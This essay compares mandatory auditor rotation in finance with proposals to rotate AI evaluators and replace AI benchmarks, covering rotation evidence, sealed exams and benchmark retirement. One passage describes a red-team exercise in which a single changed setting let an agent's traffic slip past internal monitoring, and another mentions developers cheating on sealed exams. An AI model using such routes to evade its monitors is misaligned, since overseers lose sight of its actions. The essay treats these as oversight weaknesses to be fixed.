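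In that study, published in 2003, the office concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits, given the costs and the loss of knowledge. Using surveys of audit firms and large companies, it estimated that audit-related costs in the first year after a change would be 43% to 128% above their normal level. Respondents had an interest in high estimates, since they would have had to pay for the change or give up clients. The office left firm rotation open as a later option and advised waiting several years to see how well the other reforms worked.

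The PCAOB returned to the idea in 2011 and asked for public comments. It received 684 letters, most of them opposed (Florio, 2024, *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*). In July 2013 the House passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The PCAOB dropped the project early the next year, before making a formal proposal, so the United States rejected firm rotation without trying it.

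After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Commission sought to make companies change audit firms, not just the partner in charge. It argued in 2010 that rotating partners does not remove the threat of familiarity, and that a new partner is unlikely to criticise a colleague's earlier work. It first proposed a six-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same company. The final rule allows ten years, or twenty if the company invites bids. A company that hired a new firm when the rule took effect in June 2016 therefore did not reach the ten-year limit until 2026.

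Countries that abandoned firm rotation rarely cited evidence about audits as their reason. Spain cited the expense of training new auditors and said the rule had already achieved its main aim of increasing competition, but Lennox points out that Spain dropped the rule before it had forced any company to change firms. In 1991, Canada stopped requiring its banks to rotate firms, partly because few other developed countries had such a rule. Singapore suspended its rule for local banks in 2008 because changing auditors during the financial crisis seemed too expensive. Lennox notes that this was an odd time to care less about audit quality, since most audit failures come to light when companies fail.

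### Why audit quality is hard to observe

Nearly all audits end with the auditor approving the accounts. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the auditor found nothing because the accounts were sound or because it did not look properly. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, each with its own weakness.

The most common measure of audit quality relies on accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received or paid in cash. Managers have to estimate some accruals, such as how many customers will never pay, and can use these estimates to move profit from one year to another. Researchers predict what a company's accruals should be and treat a large gap between the predicted and reported figures as a sign that the auditor let managers shift profit. But an unusual year for the business can produce the same gap.

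A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is stronger evidence because it shows that the original audit missed something. But if restatements increase after a new auditor arrives, that may reflect well on the new auditor for finding old errors. Researchers have to decide whether to count each restatement in the year of the error or the year it was discovered, and this choice can reverse their conclusion about rotation.

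Voluntary changes of auditor cause a different problem. Companies often change because of a dispute or financial trouble, so the ones that change are not typical. Suppose 10% of companies are troubled and publish wrong accounts 40% of the time, while the rest do so 5% of the time, whoever audits them. If one company in twenty changes auditor each year, and half of those are troubled, 22.5% of companies with a new auditor will publish wrong accounts, compared with about 8% of the others. New auditors will look nearly three times as bad, although the auditor makes no difference. If the law forced every company to change, 8.5% of all companies would publish wrong accounts, the same as before.

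Many studies predict the effects of mandatory rotation using data from companies that chose how long to keep their auditors. In the United States, researchers have repeatedly found better accounts at companies that have kept the same audit firm for a long time. This may be because auditors learn more about a company over time, but it may also be because healthy companies have less reason to change auditors.

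### Partner rotation in the United States

American companies did not have to name their audit partners until 2017, so researchers could rarely see when a partner had changed. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential data from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to identify these changes. It covers 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 companies by six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The data contain 3,852 changes of partner within an audit firm and 431 changes of audit firm.

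One study compared audits of the same company in different years of a partner's term, using six measures of quality. Five showed no significant trend. For accruals, the study could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year of the partner's term, so it is very unlikely to have missed a large effect.

The exception was announcements of restatements, which became about half a percentage point less likely with each year the partner stayed. Companies made such announcements in 5.9% of all years, so a difference of about 2 points between a partner's first and fifth years is not trivial. The decline fits the idea that new partners find old mistakes. But the accounts from partners' later years did not need more corrections, as they should have if partners had been growing careless.

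Rotation had clearer effects on the work itself. The table compares each year of a partner's term with the third year, and the fee column adjusts for hours.

| Year of term | Audit fee | Total audit hours | Lead partner's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4% | +2.3% | +3.3% |
| 2 | −0.4%* | +1.0% | +1.6%* |
| 4 | +0.8% | −0.5%* | −4.4% |
| 5 | +0.7%* | +0.4%* | −15.4% |

*Not statistically significant.

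A new partner added roughly 250 hours of work in the first year to an audit that took about 10,900 hours on average. The audit firm absorbed the extra work, since its fee fell slightly at the same time. Fees fell mainly in cities where audit firms compete hard, which suggests that clients use a change of partner to bargain for lower fees.

The fall in the lead partner's hours in the fifth year looks like the loss of interest that Pitt described, but part of it may be a handover. In earlier data that combined all partners' hours, the total rose by 2.5% in the fifth year, and Gipper and colleagues suggest that the incoming partner was already following the work. They found no matching fall in quality.

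These results do not show that rotation is useless. All the partners worked under the five-year limit, so the study can compare their first and fifth years but has no data on longer tenures. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline. American auditors also face lawsuits and regular inspections, which may keep them careful even without rotation.

Changing the whole firm had larger effects. By the study's estimates, the new firm charged about 14% less than usual in the first year and worked about 10% more hours. That increase in work is far smaller than the cost increases predicted in the 2003 government study, although those also included the company's own spending. The new firms were more likely to report weak financial controls at companies whose accounts later proved wrong, which supports the argument for a fresh look. But PCAOB inspectors were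 about 11 percentage points more likely to find a serious fault in the new firm's audit, as the argument about lost knowledge would predict. No rule had forced these companies to change firms, so neither result is a reliable guide to compulsory rotation.

Voluntary changes of audit partner can mislead researchers. About 38% of partner changes came before the five-year limit. Some of these early changes had an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion. The unexplained ones were more likely when the company had to correct its accounts or when inspectors had found a fault in the audit. A researcher who mixed these cases with routine rotations would find poor audits around changes of partner and might blame the change, even though the poor audit had probably come first.

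### Partner rotation in China

China offers a more direct measure of what auditors do, because audit firms there must report each client's pre-audit and post-audit profit to the Ministry of Finance. If managers draft a profit of 100 million yuan and the published figure is 92 million, the auditor presumably insisted on a correction of 8 million. Lennox, Wu and Zhang used these records in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) and found that corrections were more frequent in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

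This is some of the best evidence for rotation, because both increases match its supporters' predictions. The departing partner expects a successor to check the work, and the successor looks at the accounts afresh. Frequent corrections may instead mean that managers drafted worse accounts, but there is no obvious reason for that to happen in exactly those two years.

Winn, commenting on an earlier version of the study, raises a more serious alternative explanation. The ministry collects the profit figures to decide which audits to inspect. If partners expect inspectors to pay special attention to audits just before and after a change, they may make more corrections to satisfy the inspectors, and rotation itself may contribute little.

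The Chinese rules also differ from American ones. Partners sign audit reports by name, so a mistake can damage their personal reputation. They may return to a client after two years, compared with five in the United States, and by one count up to 46% of them do. A partner who expects to return has a stronger reason to leave the accounts in good order, but also to stay friendly with the managers. In Taiwan, which rotates both partners who sign each report, a 2009 study found no significant change in accruals.

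### Italy's two rotation rules

Between 2006 and 2012, Italy required companies to change their lead audit partner after six years and their audit firm after nine. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) used this rule in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* to test whether changing the firm affects audit quality beyond the effect of changing the partner. They studied 1,100 annual accounts from 227 listed companies and excluded voluntary changes. The sample had 150 compulsory partner changes, 76 of which were also changes of firm.

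One of their measures concerns working capital, which here means mainly unpaid customer bills and unsold goods, minus the bills the company itself has yet to pay. It should grow roughly in line with sales:

abnormal amount = | W₁ − W₀ × (S₁ / S₀) |

W is working capital as a share of the company's assets, S is sales, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for last year and this year. Suppose working capital was 20% of assets last year and sales have grown by 10%. The formula predicts 22%. If the actual figure is 30%, the abnormal amount is 8% of assets, perhaps because the company has booked sales that its customers never agreed to.

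In years when the partner changed, this measure was lower by 36% of its average value, and two other measures of unexplained profit by 26%. Changing the firm as well brought no further improvement, and on the working capital measure it made the accounts significantly worse than changing the partner alone. Horton and colleagues also examined 63 changes of firm from 1993 to 2004, before Italy had a partner rule, and found no clear benefit either.

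They also tested whether investors trusted the accounts more, by measuring how closely share prices followed reported profits. The link was stronger when the partner changed and weaker when the firm changed too. However, both differences disappeared when they compared each rotation year only with the year before it. The improvement in the accounts still appeared in that comparison, though with weaker statistical support.

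The Italian estimate of the partner effect may be too high by chance, because it rests on only 74 changes of partner that did not also involve a change of firm. Abnormal accruals averaged 10.1% of assets, so a 36% reduction is 3.6% of assets. Gipper and colleagues used a different measure of accruals, but they could have detected a change about fifty times smaller and found none. It is hard to believe that replacing one person matters so much more in Italy than in the United States.

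Italy's firm rotation could also explain why the two studies differ. An Italian partner knows that a rival firm will eventually take over the audit and may expose bad work, so each partner in the current firm has a reason to correct problems early. An American partner normally hands over to a colleague, who has less reason to embarrass the firm. Partner rotation might therefore work only when firms must rotate too, even though the years in which firms change show no benefit. Horton and colleagues could not test this because Italy never had partner rotation alone.

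### Results from 128 studies

Florio collected 128 studies from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 were favourable to rotation, 41 were unfavourable, 33 found no clear effect, and 11 reached different conclusions about rotating partners and rotating firms. Among the 92 that dealt mainly with audit quality, 32 were favourable, 29 were unfavourable, 22 found no clear effect, and 9 reached different conclusions about partners and firms.

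It would be wrong to conclude from the near-tie that rotation does nothing. The results depend heavily on where and how researchers looked.

| Type of evidence | General result |
|---|---|
| Company records from Brazil, Italy, Nigeria and Turkey, which had firm rotation | More positive than neutral, none negative |
| Company records from Indonesia and South Korea, which tried firm rotation and dropped it | Negative |
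| US records on how long companies keep their audit firm | Negative |
| Experiments that simulate firm rotation | No sign of the harm found in US records |
| Partner rotation where it is compulsory | About half positive, half neutral or negative |

Much of the evidence against firm rotation therefore comes from places that have never required it. Of the 80 studies that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 covered places without such a rule, and 26 of the 80 were American. Most of the American studies inferred the effect of a rule from voluntary relationships between companies and auditors, which is weak evidence for the reasons given above. The favourable results from countries with a rule deserve more weight, but those countries may have kept the rule because it suited them.

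Several studies of Spanish records concluded that firm rotation made auditors more independent, and Florio finds it surprising that Spain dropped its rotation rule. But if the rule never forced a company to change audit firms, these studies can show at most how auditors behaved when they expected a change.

The tally also depends on how a reader classifies each paper. Florio co-wrote a 2015 study of Italy with Corbella and colleagues, and counts it as showing that firm rotation improved audits. Horton and colleagues describe the same study as finding no significant effect in the year of the change. On South Korea, Florio cites two studies that found worse audits under firm rotation, while Horton and colleagues cite one from 2009 that found better ones. A simple count also gives a survey of 21 people the same weight as an analysis of 87,000 company accounts.

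Before South Africa's rule took effect, auditors and finance directors there warned of high costs. Audit committee heads at companies that changed firms early later said that the fresh perspective had been more valuable, and the loss of knowledge less harmful, than they had expected. But these companies had chosen to change early, so they probably had the least to fear from changing.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the market for audits. All the studies of market concentration that Florio found weighed against firm rotation, but they were all forecasts or opinion surveys from countries that didn't require it. By November 2022, Florio had found no study of how the EU's 2016 reform affected concentration or audit quality, although the reform was supposed to reduce the first and improve the second.

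### Inspection as an alternative

An inspector can review an audit afresh without removing the auditor. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. It picks some of each firm's audits, mostly risky ones, and checks whether the auditor collected enough evidence. It publishes the serious faults without naming the clients, and it can impose penalties. Before 2002, American audit firms reviewed each other every three years and did not publish the results.

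Inspection keeps the auditor's knowledge of the client, and an inspector, unlike a rival firm, has no hope of winning the contract. Its main limit is coverage, since the PCAOB inspected only about 9% of the audits in Gipper and colleagues' data. It found a serious lack of evidence in 34% of the audits it inspected, but that figure is a poor guide to the rest because it deliberately chose risky cases.

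Winn ran an experiment to see how inspection and partner rotation work together. The participants were 98 auditors from three firms, nearly two-thirds of them partners, and the main analysis used 85. Each played a partner with two current clients and one future client:

1. The auditors read that they had spent 1,440 hours on the larger client last year. Half of them learned that they would have to give it up next year.
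2. Within each half, some learned that the risk of a PCAOB inspection of that client was high and others that it was low.
3. All of them then planned their hours for the coming year and decided how large a correction to demand for a suspected error of $500,000.

When the risk of inspection was low, auditors who were about to leave planned 62 fewer hours for the client, a cut of 4.3%. When the risk was high, they planned 7 fewer, a cut not significantly different from zero. The departing auditors moved time to their future client. When participants were asked afterwards what real partners do in their last year, they predicted slightly more effort on average, the opposite of their own plans. This is a good reason not to rely on surveys in which auditors predict the effects of a rule.

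Neither rotation nor inspection changed the size of the correction the auditors demanded. The experiment was a poor test of this, because the instructions gave $500,000 as the most likely figure and most participants used it. The results on hours point the same way but are statistically weaker when Winn includes the 13 auditors left out of the main analysis. Seven of them had misunderstood their instructions, and six gave extreme answers.

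Effort also fell in South Korea, where auditors worked fewer hours in the three years before a compulsory change of firm. But Korean companies also had to keep an audit firm for at least three years, so the auditors may have relaxed because nobody could dismiss them.

Evidence that inspection improves real audits is thinner. Winn cites a 2013 study by Lamoreaux that compared auditors in countries that allow PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that bar them. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. But countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

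Inspection can also lead auditors to focus on what inspectors will see. In Winn's experiment, auditors facing a high risk of inspection planned significantly more hours only for documentation, the written record that inspectors read. Good records help a successor, and an inspector cannot check work that nobody wrote down. But the auditors did not plan significantly more time for reviewing the accounts or the tests behind them, where they would be most likely to find an error.

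## Proposals to rotate AI evaluators and replace tests

AI evaluation has no rotation rules like those in auditing, only suggestions. The most direct is in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper about outsiders who work inside AI companies. It suggests that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews of the same developer.

### What the proposals ask for

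Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have the same access to systems, staff and documents as the developer's own risk assessors. The evaluators would remain embedded continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what stops those agents from exceeding their permissions, and whether its models pursue the goals they should.

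An evaluator in this position shares an office with the people they judge and may hope for further work or a job from them. The paper proposes rotating evaluators to keep them from becoming too familiar with those people. It also suggests that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and wait a period before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. According to the paper, the drawbacks of rotation are that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning and that there must be enough evaluators to take turns. If there are too few, colleagues from the evaluator's organisation who do not work at the developer could review the findings instead.

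The paper presents rotation only as an option and leaves it out of its recommended terms. Rotation also fits poorly with the paper's main recommendation, continuous assessment, which has no separate reviews between which to change evaluators. An evaluator could still replace its team members one at a time.

The first embedded assessment suggests what a new evaluator would have to relearn after a rotation. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing a single software setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from another source, so most of it would probably have escaped monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate bug left helper agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

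Review by colleagues outside the developer may be a weak substitute for rotation, because they can't check a finding properly if they aren't allowed to see the evidence for it. After the March exercise, METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report but shared only a redacted version with some of its own staff.

In the summary of *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list three safeguards: disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under review. They do not list rotation, but they want a large pool of auditors instead of a few who return repeatedly, partly because a larger pool would use more varied methods.

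Legislators have focused on making assessment compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. The assessment requirement does not limit how long a developer may keep the same organisation, though conflict-of-interest regulations could. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, but the bill does not require a different organisation to carry it out.

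AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. It argues instead for compulsory insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on the assessment. Rotation alone would not solve the problem. Evaluators would lose less by angering one client, but they would regularly need new clients, who may prefer someone lenient. Having a regulator choose each successor would avoid this.

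### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and auditing as precedents for rotation and waiting periods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant, and its policy limits each inspector to seven years at one site. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at those with over $500 billion in assets. It normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years.

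The banking law that the paper cites bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised until a year has passed. This removes a reason to be lenient in the hope of a job, but it does not require rotation, so an examiner could supervise the same bank for decades.

Under the nuclear and banking limits, the person changes but the organisation stays the same, as with partner rotation in auditing. A new resident inspector has the same training and manual as the last one and reports to the same agency. The closest equivalent in AI would be for METR to replace its team at Anthropic with other METR staff. That might prevent friendships from affecting the findings, but the new team would probably use much the same tests.

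### Who evaluated whom by late 2026

| Date | Developer | Outside evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each other | Safety tests of the other company's models |
| February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | METR | Risks from agents used inside the companies |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Three-week attack on agent monitoring |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six-day investigation of a hacking incident |
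| From October 2026 | Anthropic | METR | Continuing embedded assessment |
| From November 2026 | OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | First phase of embedded assessments |

None of these arrangements appears to require rotation, and the same evaluator tends to return. METR lists October 2025 and March 2026 reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its models. METR (2026) then reviewed a section of another Anthropic risk report, on the automation of AI research. It published a review and an update, and expected Anthropic to revise the report as the update anticipated. This kind of follow-up is easier for an evaluator who remembers what the company promised.

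Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadlines announced so far cover hiring the auditors and setting standards for internal controls, but not replacing the auditors later.

At least three evaluators serve several developers. METR has assessed four and now works inside two, and the American and British government institutes have both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Assessing four companies let METR compare them and see, for example, that some tracked their use of computing power more thoroughly than others. An evaluator with several clients also has less to lose from offending one of them. But if METR's methods miss a type of failure, METR can miss it at all four companies.

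Rotating evaluators among the same developers would not increase the number of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff for this work, including 21 to 50 people at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Anthropic's current METR team has six members. If five developers each hosted three teams of that size, they would need 90 people, more than METR and Apollo then employed together.

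### When evaluators share their methods

Auditors rotate because they can become too close to a client, but AI evaluators and developers who have never met can share a blind spot if they all learned to test in the same way.

The 2008 Chinese milk scandal, one of the safety failures that Brundage and colleagues discuss, is an example from another field. Contaminated baby formula put thousands of infants in hospital. Suppliers had added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, because the standard test estimated protein by measuring nitrogen. A second laboratory using that test would have been fooled too, no matter how independent it was, so detecting the fraud required a different test.

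Suppose an AI model has 100 flaws, 30 of which no evaluator's methods can detect. Each evaluator finds 60 of the other 70, so each misses 40 in total. Evaluators' misses among those 70 are independent of one another. The table compares these evaluators with others who also miss 40 each but whose misses are all independent.

| Number of evaluators | Flaws that all miss, shared methods | Flaws that all miss, independent methods |
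|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 30.2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 30.03 | 2.6 |

When evaluators share methods, the second helps somewhat and the third adds almost nothing. The total for three is 30 + 70 × (1/7)³, or about 30.2, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 30. With independent methods, the total for three is 100 × 0.4³, or 6.4.

The figure of 30 is invented, and no study appears to have measured how much real AI evaluators' blind spots overlap. The overlap would be hard to measure because agreement between evaluators can hide the flaws they both miss. In the example with shared methods, evaluators A and B each find 60 flaws, and B finds about 51 of A's 60, or about 86%. If B found the same share of all flaws, the total would be 60 / 0.86, or about 70. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, and it works if every fish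 can be caught. Here it counts only the flaws that the shared methods can find and misses the other 30.

An evaluator with unusual methods can therefore be more useful than one with a better record. Suppose a specialist finds only 10 of the 100 flaws, but all 10 are among the 30 that the others can't find. Adding this specialist to one ordinary evaluator reduces the missed flaws from 40 to 30. Adding a second ordinary evaluator, who finds six times as many flaws as the specialist, reduces them only to 31.4.

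The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders repeat the developer's tests or review its reasoning. They may find mistakes in how the developer ran a test, but because they work within its framework, they miss most of what it leaves out. In a robustness assessment, outsiders choose their own methods. The Forum argues that agreement between independent parties strengthens confidence when they have used different methods. The difference in methods matters because agreement between similar methods adds little.

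Brundage and colleagues want a mature auditing profession to use standard criteria and procedures so that results from different companies are comparable. But the more closely auditors follow the same procedure, the more flaws they will all miss. The proposal partly addresses this by letting auditors choose their measures and change scope during an assessment, and by keeping a place for loosely structured attacks on a system. Another precaution would be to reserve part of every assessment for methods that the previous evaluator did not use.

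### One after another, or side by side

A company could hire several evaluators at once instead of rotating them one after another. The next table extends the shared-methods example to three yearly reviews of the same system. The assumptions are that the developer fixes every flaw an evaluator finds, that no new flaws appear, and that an evaluator who misses a flaw once will miss it again.

| Arrangement | Flaws left after year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 | Reviews paid for |
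|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator each year | 40 | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| New evaluator each year | 40 | 31.4 | 30.2 | 3 |
| Three evaluators each year | 30.2 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 9 |

Under these assumptions, rotating evaluators have found as much by the third year as the parallel teams, with a third of the reviews. The developer could do equally well by hiring three evaluators in the first year and none afterwards, but then nobody would be watching for changes.

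Rotation loses this advantage if the system changes completely between reviews. Suppose each year's model has 100 new flaws. A new evaluator then misses 40 of them every year, as the old one would, while three evaluators working in parallel miss 30.2. AI developers release models every few months, so a new evaluator will often examine a different model from the one its predecessor examined. Rotation should help more with things that last, such as a company's monitoring software or its procedure for approving a release.

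A new evaluator may also do worse at first, as inspectors of American audits found when companies changed audit firms. If a new evaluator misses a quarter of the reachable flaws instead of a seventh, it will miss 47.5 flaws in all, compared with 40 for one that knows the company. With a new model every year, yearly rotation would then be worse than no rotation. Having the old and new teams work together for a while would reduce this loss but would need twice as many people during the overlap.

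Using evaluators in parallel also makes their disagreements easier to interpret. If two evaluators test the same model in the same week and disagree, probably at least one made a mistake or they used different definitions, whereas if they test a year apart, the model may have changed. But evaluators who stay for years can all grow close to the company, so working in parallel does not remove the original reason for rotation.

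OpenAI's four assessors come closest to a parallel arrangement, and they have different specialities. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception, while Transluce often examines what happens inside a model. But each works within an agreed scope. If those scopes do not overlap, OpenAI gets wider coverage but no second opinion on any area.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on models that the other had already tested, which provided second opinions. Rivals have little reason to be lenient with each other, and they have the money and expertise for thorough tests. But they may have a reason to exaggerate each other's flaws, and two companies that hire from the same small field are likely to share some blind spots.

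Nobody appears to have measured whether rotating or adding AI evaluators changes what they find. Brundage and colleagues suggest two measurements that would help: checking whether auditors reach the same conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat an assessment with equal access. The extra assessments in the FRONTIER Act could provide such data if officials assigned them to a different organisation and did not show it the first report.

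### A sealed exam for language models

Replacing the test is easier than replacing the evaluator, because it does not require a second organisation. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an occasional exam modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. It would work as follows:

1. The organisers publish the rules, including the input format, time limits and scoring policy, and invite anyone to propose difficult tasks.
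2. A small committee selects the tasks and locks them in an encrypted file. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, so that people can later check that nobody changed it.
3. Developers commit to a fixed version of their model before they know what the tasks are.
4. The organisers run all the models with the same software and settings.
5. They publish the scores, followed by the tasks and the scoring programs.

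Even the types of task stay secret until the exam, so developers cannot train on large numbers of imitations. This is stricter than ARC-AGI, whose public puzzles show developers what kind of hidden puzzle to expect. The protection would probably weaken over time, because developers could study the published exam papers from earlier years, as human contestants do.

Committing to one version beforehand also prevents a developer from trying 27 versions on the exam and publishing the best. Developers can still compare versions privately on other tests, as Cruz and Aji acknowledge, but they can't choose the one that scored highest on this exam by luck.

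Closed models are harder to check. Their developers could log the tasks, but this would do little harm, since the organisers use them only once and publish them soon afterwards. The more serious risk is that the developer changes the model during the exam or secretly gives it extra tools. The organisers could ask some questions twice and look for inconsistent answers, but a developer who cheated carefully would still pass. Cruz and Aji therefore want to report the results for closed models separately, as less certain.

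With only a few tasks, the ranking may depend on which ones the committee chose. If a model's success rate varies between task types with a standard deviation of 15 points, its average over ten types has a standard error of about 4.7 points, which is enough to change the order of models with close scores. Publishing a separate score for each task helps readers see whether a model won because of one favourable subject.

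The open invitation is the part most likely to reveal omissions, since outsiders may think of failures the organisers have missed. Cruz and Aji ask each task's author to say what kind of failure it is meant to expose. But they also prefer tasks a program can mark, which would discourage proposals about subtler failures, such as a model that gradually makes a user more confident in a false belief.

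A stricter version of the exam would have question writers start only after developers have frozen their models. Developers could not then have trained those models on the questions, even if the committee leaked them. The main drawback is delay. If each task took 4.6 hours, as in MCP-Atlas, 20 experts working full time would need about three weeks to write 500 tasks, which is a long wait for a company with a model ready for release. New questions can also resemble old ones on the web, so familiarity could still give some models an advantage.

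Cruz and Aji have not run an Olympiad, so its effect is unknown. One precedent for parts of it is TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. TREC has used surprise topics and central judging, but its participants know what sort of task to expect.

### When to retire a test

The rule in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* drops a benchmark once the top five models solve more than 90% of it on average. A fixed trigger prevents the people who run a test from keeping it merely because it is popular or makes a sponsor look good.

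The rule's yearly cycle already looks too slow. In February 2026 the index named ARC-AGI-2 as a planned replacement for tests that were becoming less useful, and listed a score of 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an OpenAI model from December 2025. By November, nine months later, five models had averaged about 94% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, which was enough to pass the rule's trigger.

A trigger based only on high scores can also miss a test that needs replacing. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro's original public set, a model that doesn't cheat may never score far above 70%. The test would then stop separating the leading models while still appearing to leave plenty of room for higher scores. The same happens when the best models are tied at a lower score, as on LiveBench. A better rule would also retire or repair a test when the differences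 between the leading models are no larger than chance would produce.

Neither version of the rule accounts for what a test omits. A safety test that never includes reworded harmful requests could stay in use for years, or be replaced by a harder test with the same gap. The index's requirement that a replacement differ in kind from the remaining tests should help if whoever applies the rule takes that requirement seriously.

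### Keeping scores comparable

When a tester replaces a test, a lower score may mean that the new test is harder, that the new model is worse, or both. To account for this, the index joins the old and new series over their 90-day overlap. If the best score during the overlap is 92% on the old test and 40% on its replacement, multiplying later scores by 92/40, or 2.3, makes the series continuous. A rise to 50% on the new test then raises the joined series from 92 to 115.

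This technique suits prices better than test scores. A 25% rise in price means the same thing for bread and for cars, but a rise from 40% to 50% on a hard test may not match the progress shown by any particular change on an easy one. The tester could equally well have added 52 points to each new score, and the series would have risen only from 92 to 102.

One conversion factor also can't work for every model. When Terminal-Bench moved from version 2.1 to 3.0, Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8%, a factor of about 2.5. Opus 4.8's score fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. Multiplying Opus 4.8's new score by Fable 5's factor gives about 52%, far below its actual score on version 2.1. The index can use a single factor because it follows only the best score, but a leaderboard can't.

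Examination boards use a better method: they repeat some questions from one year to the next. Suppose last year's model scored 70% on last year's test, both overall and on the questions that the tester will repeat. This year's model scores 60% on the new questions, which looks like a decline, but 80% on the repeated ones.

| Model | Repeated questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 70% | about 47% (estimated) |
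| This year's | 80% | 60% |

The estimate uses the simplest form of item response theory, the method behind GIM's scale, and treats all questions within each set as equally hard. It measures ability by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the repeated questions, the new model is ahead by ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.54. Subtracting the same amount from its result on the new questions gives ln(0.60/0.40) − 0.54 = −0.13. This corresponds to a score of about 47% for the older model, so the new model is better and the new test is harder.

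The method needs many repeated questions. With 50, the 10-point difference between the models has a standard error of up to 8.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200, the standard error is at most 4.3 points.

The repeated questions also have to stay secret for longer than the rest. If leaks raised the new model's score on them from 74% to 80%, nearly two-thirds of its apparent improvement would be false. The error would also affect other comparisons, because the new questions would look harder than they are. Because the repeated questions must stay secret, the Olympiad can't use this method if it publishes every task after each exam.

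Its organisers could rerun old models on the new questions instead. A model with downloadable weights does not change, so a tester can run the same one every year and use its scores to judge how much harder the test has become. Older closed models are less dependable for this because developers may withdraw them. Rerunning models also costs money, which is why ARC Prize did not retest six older models when it changed its instructions.
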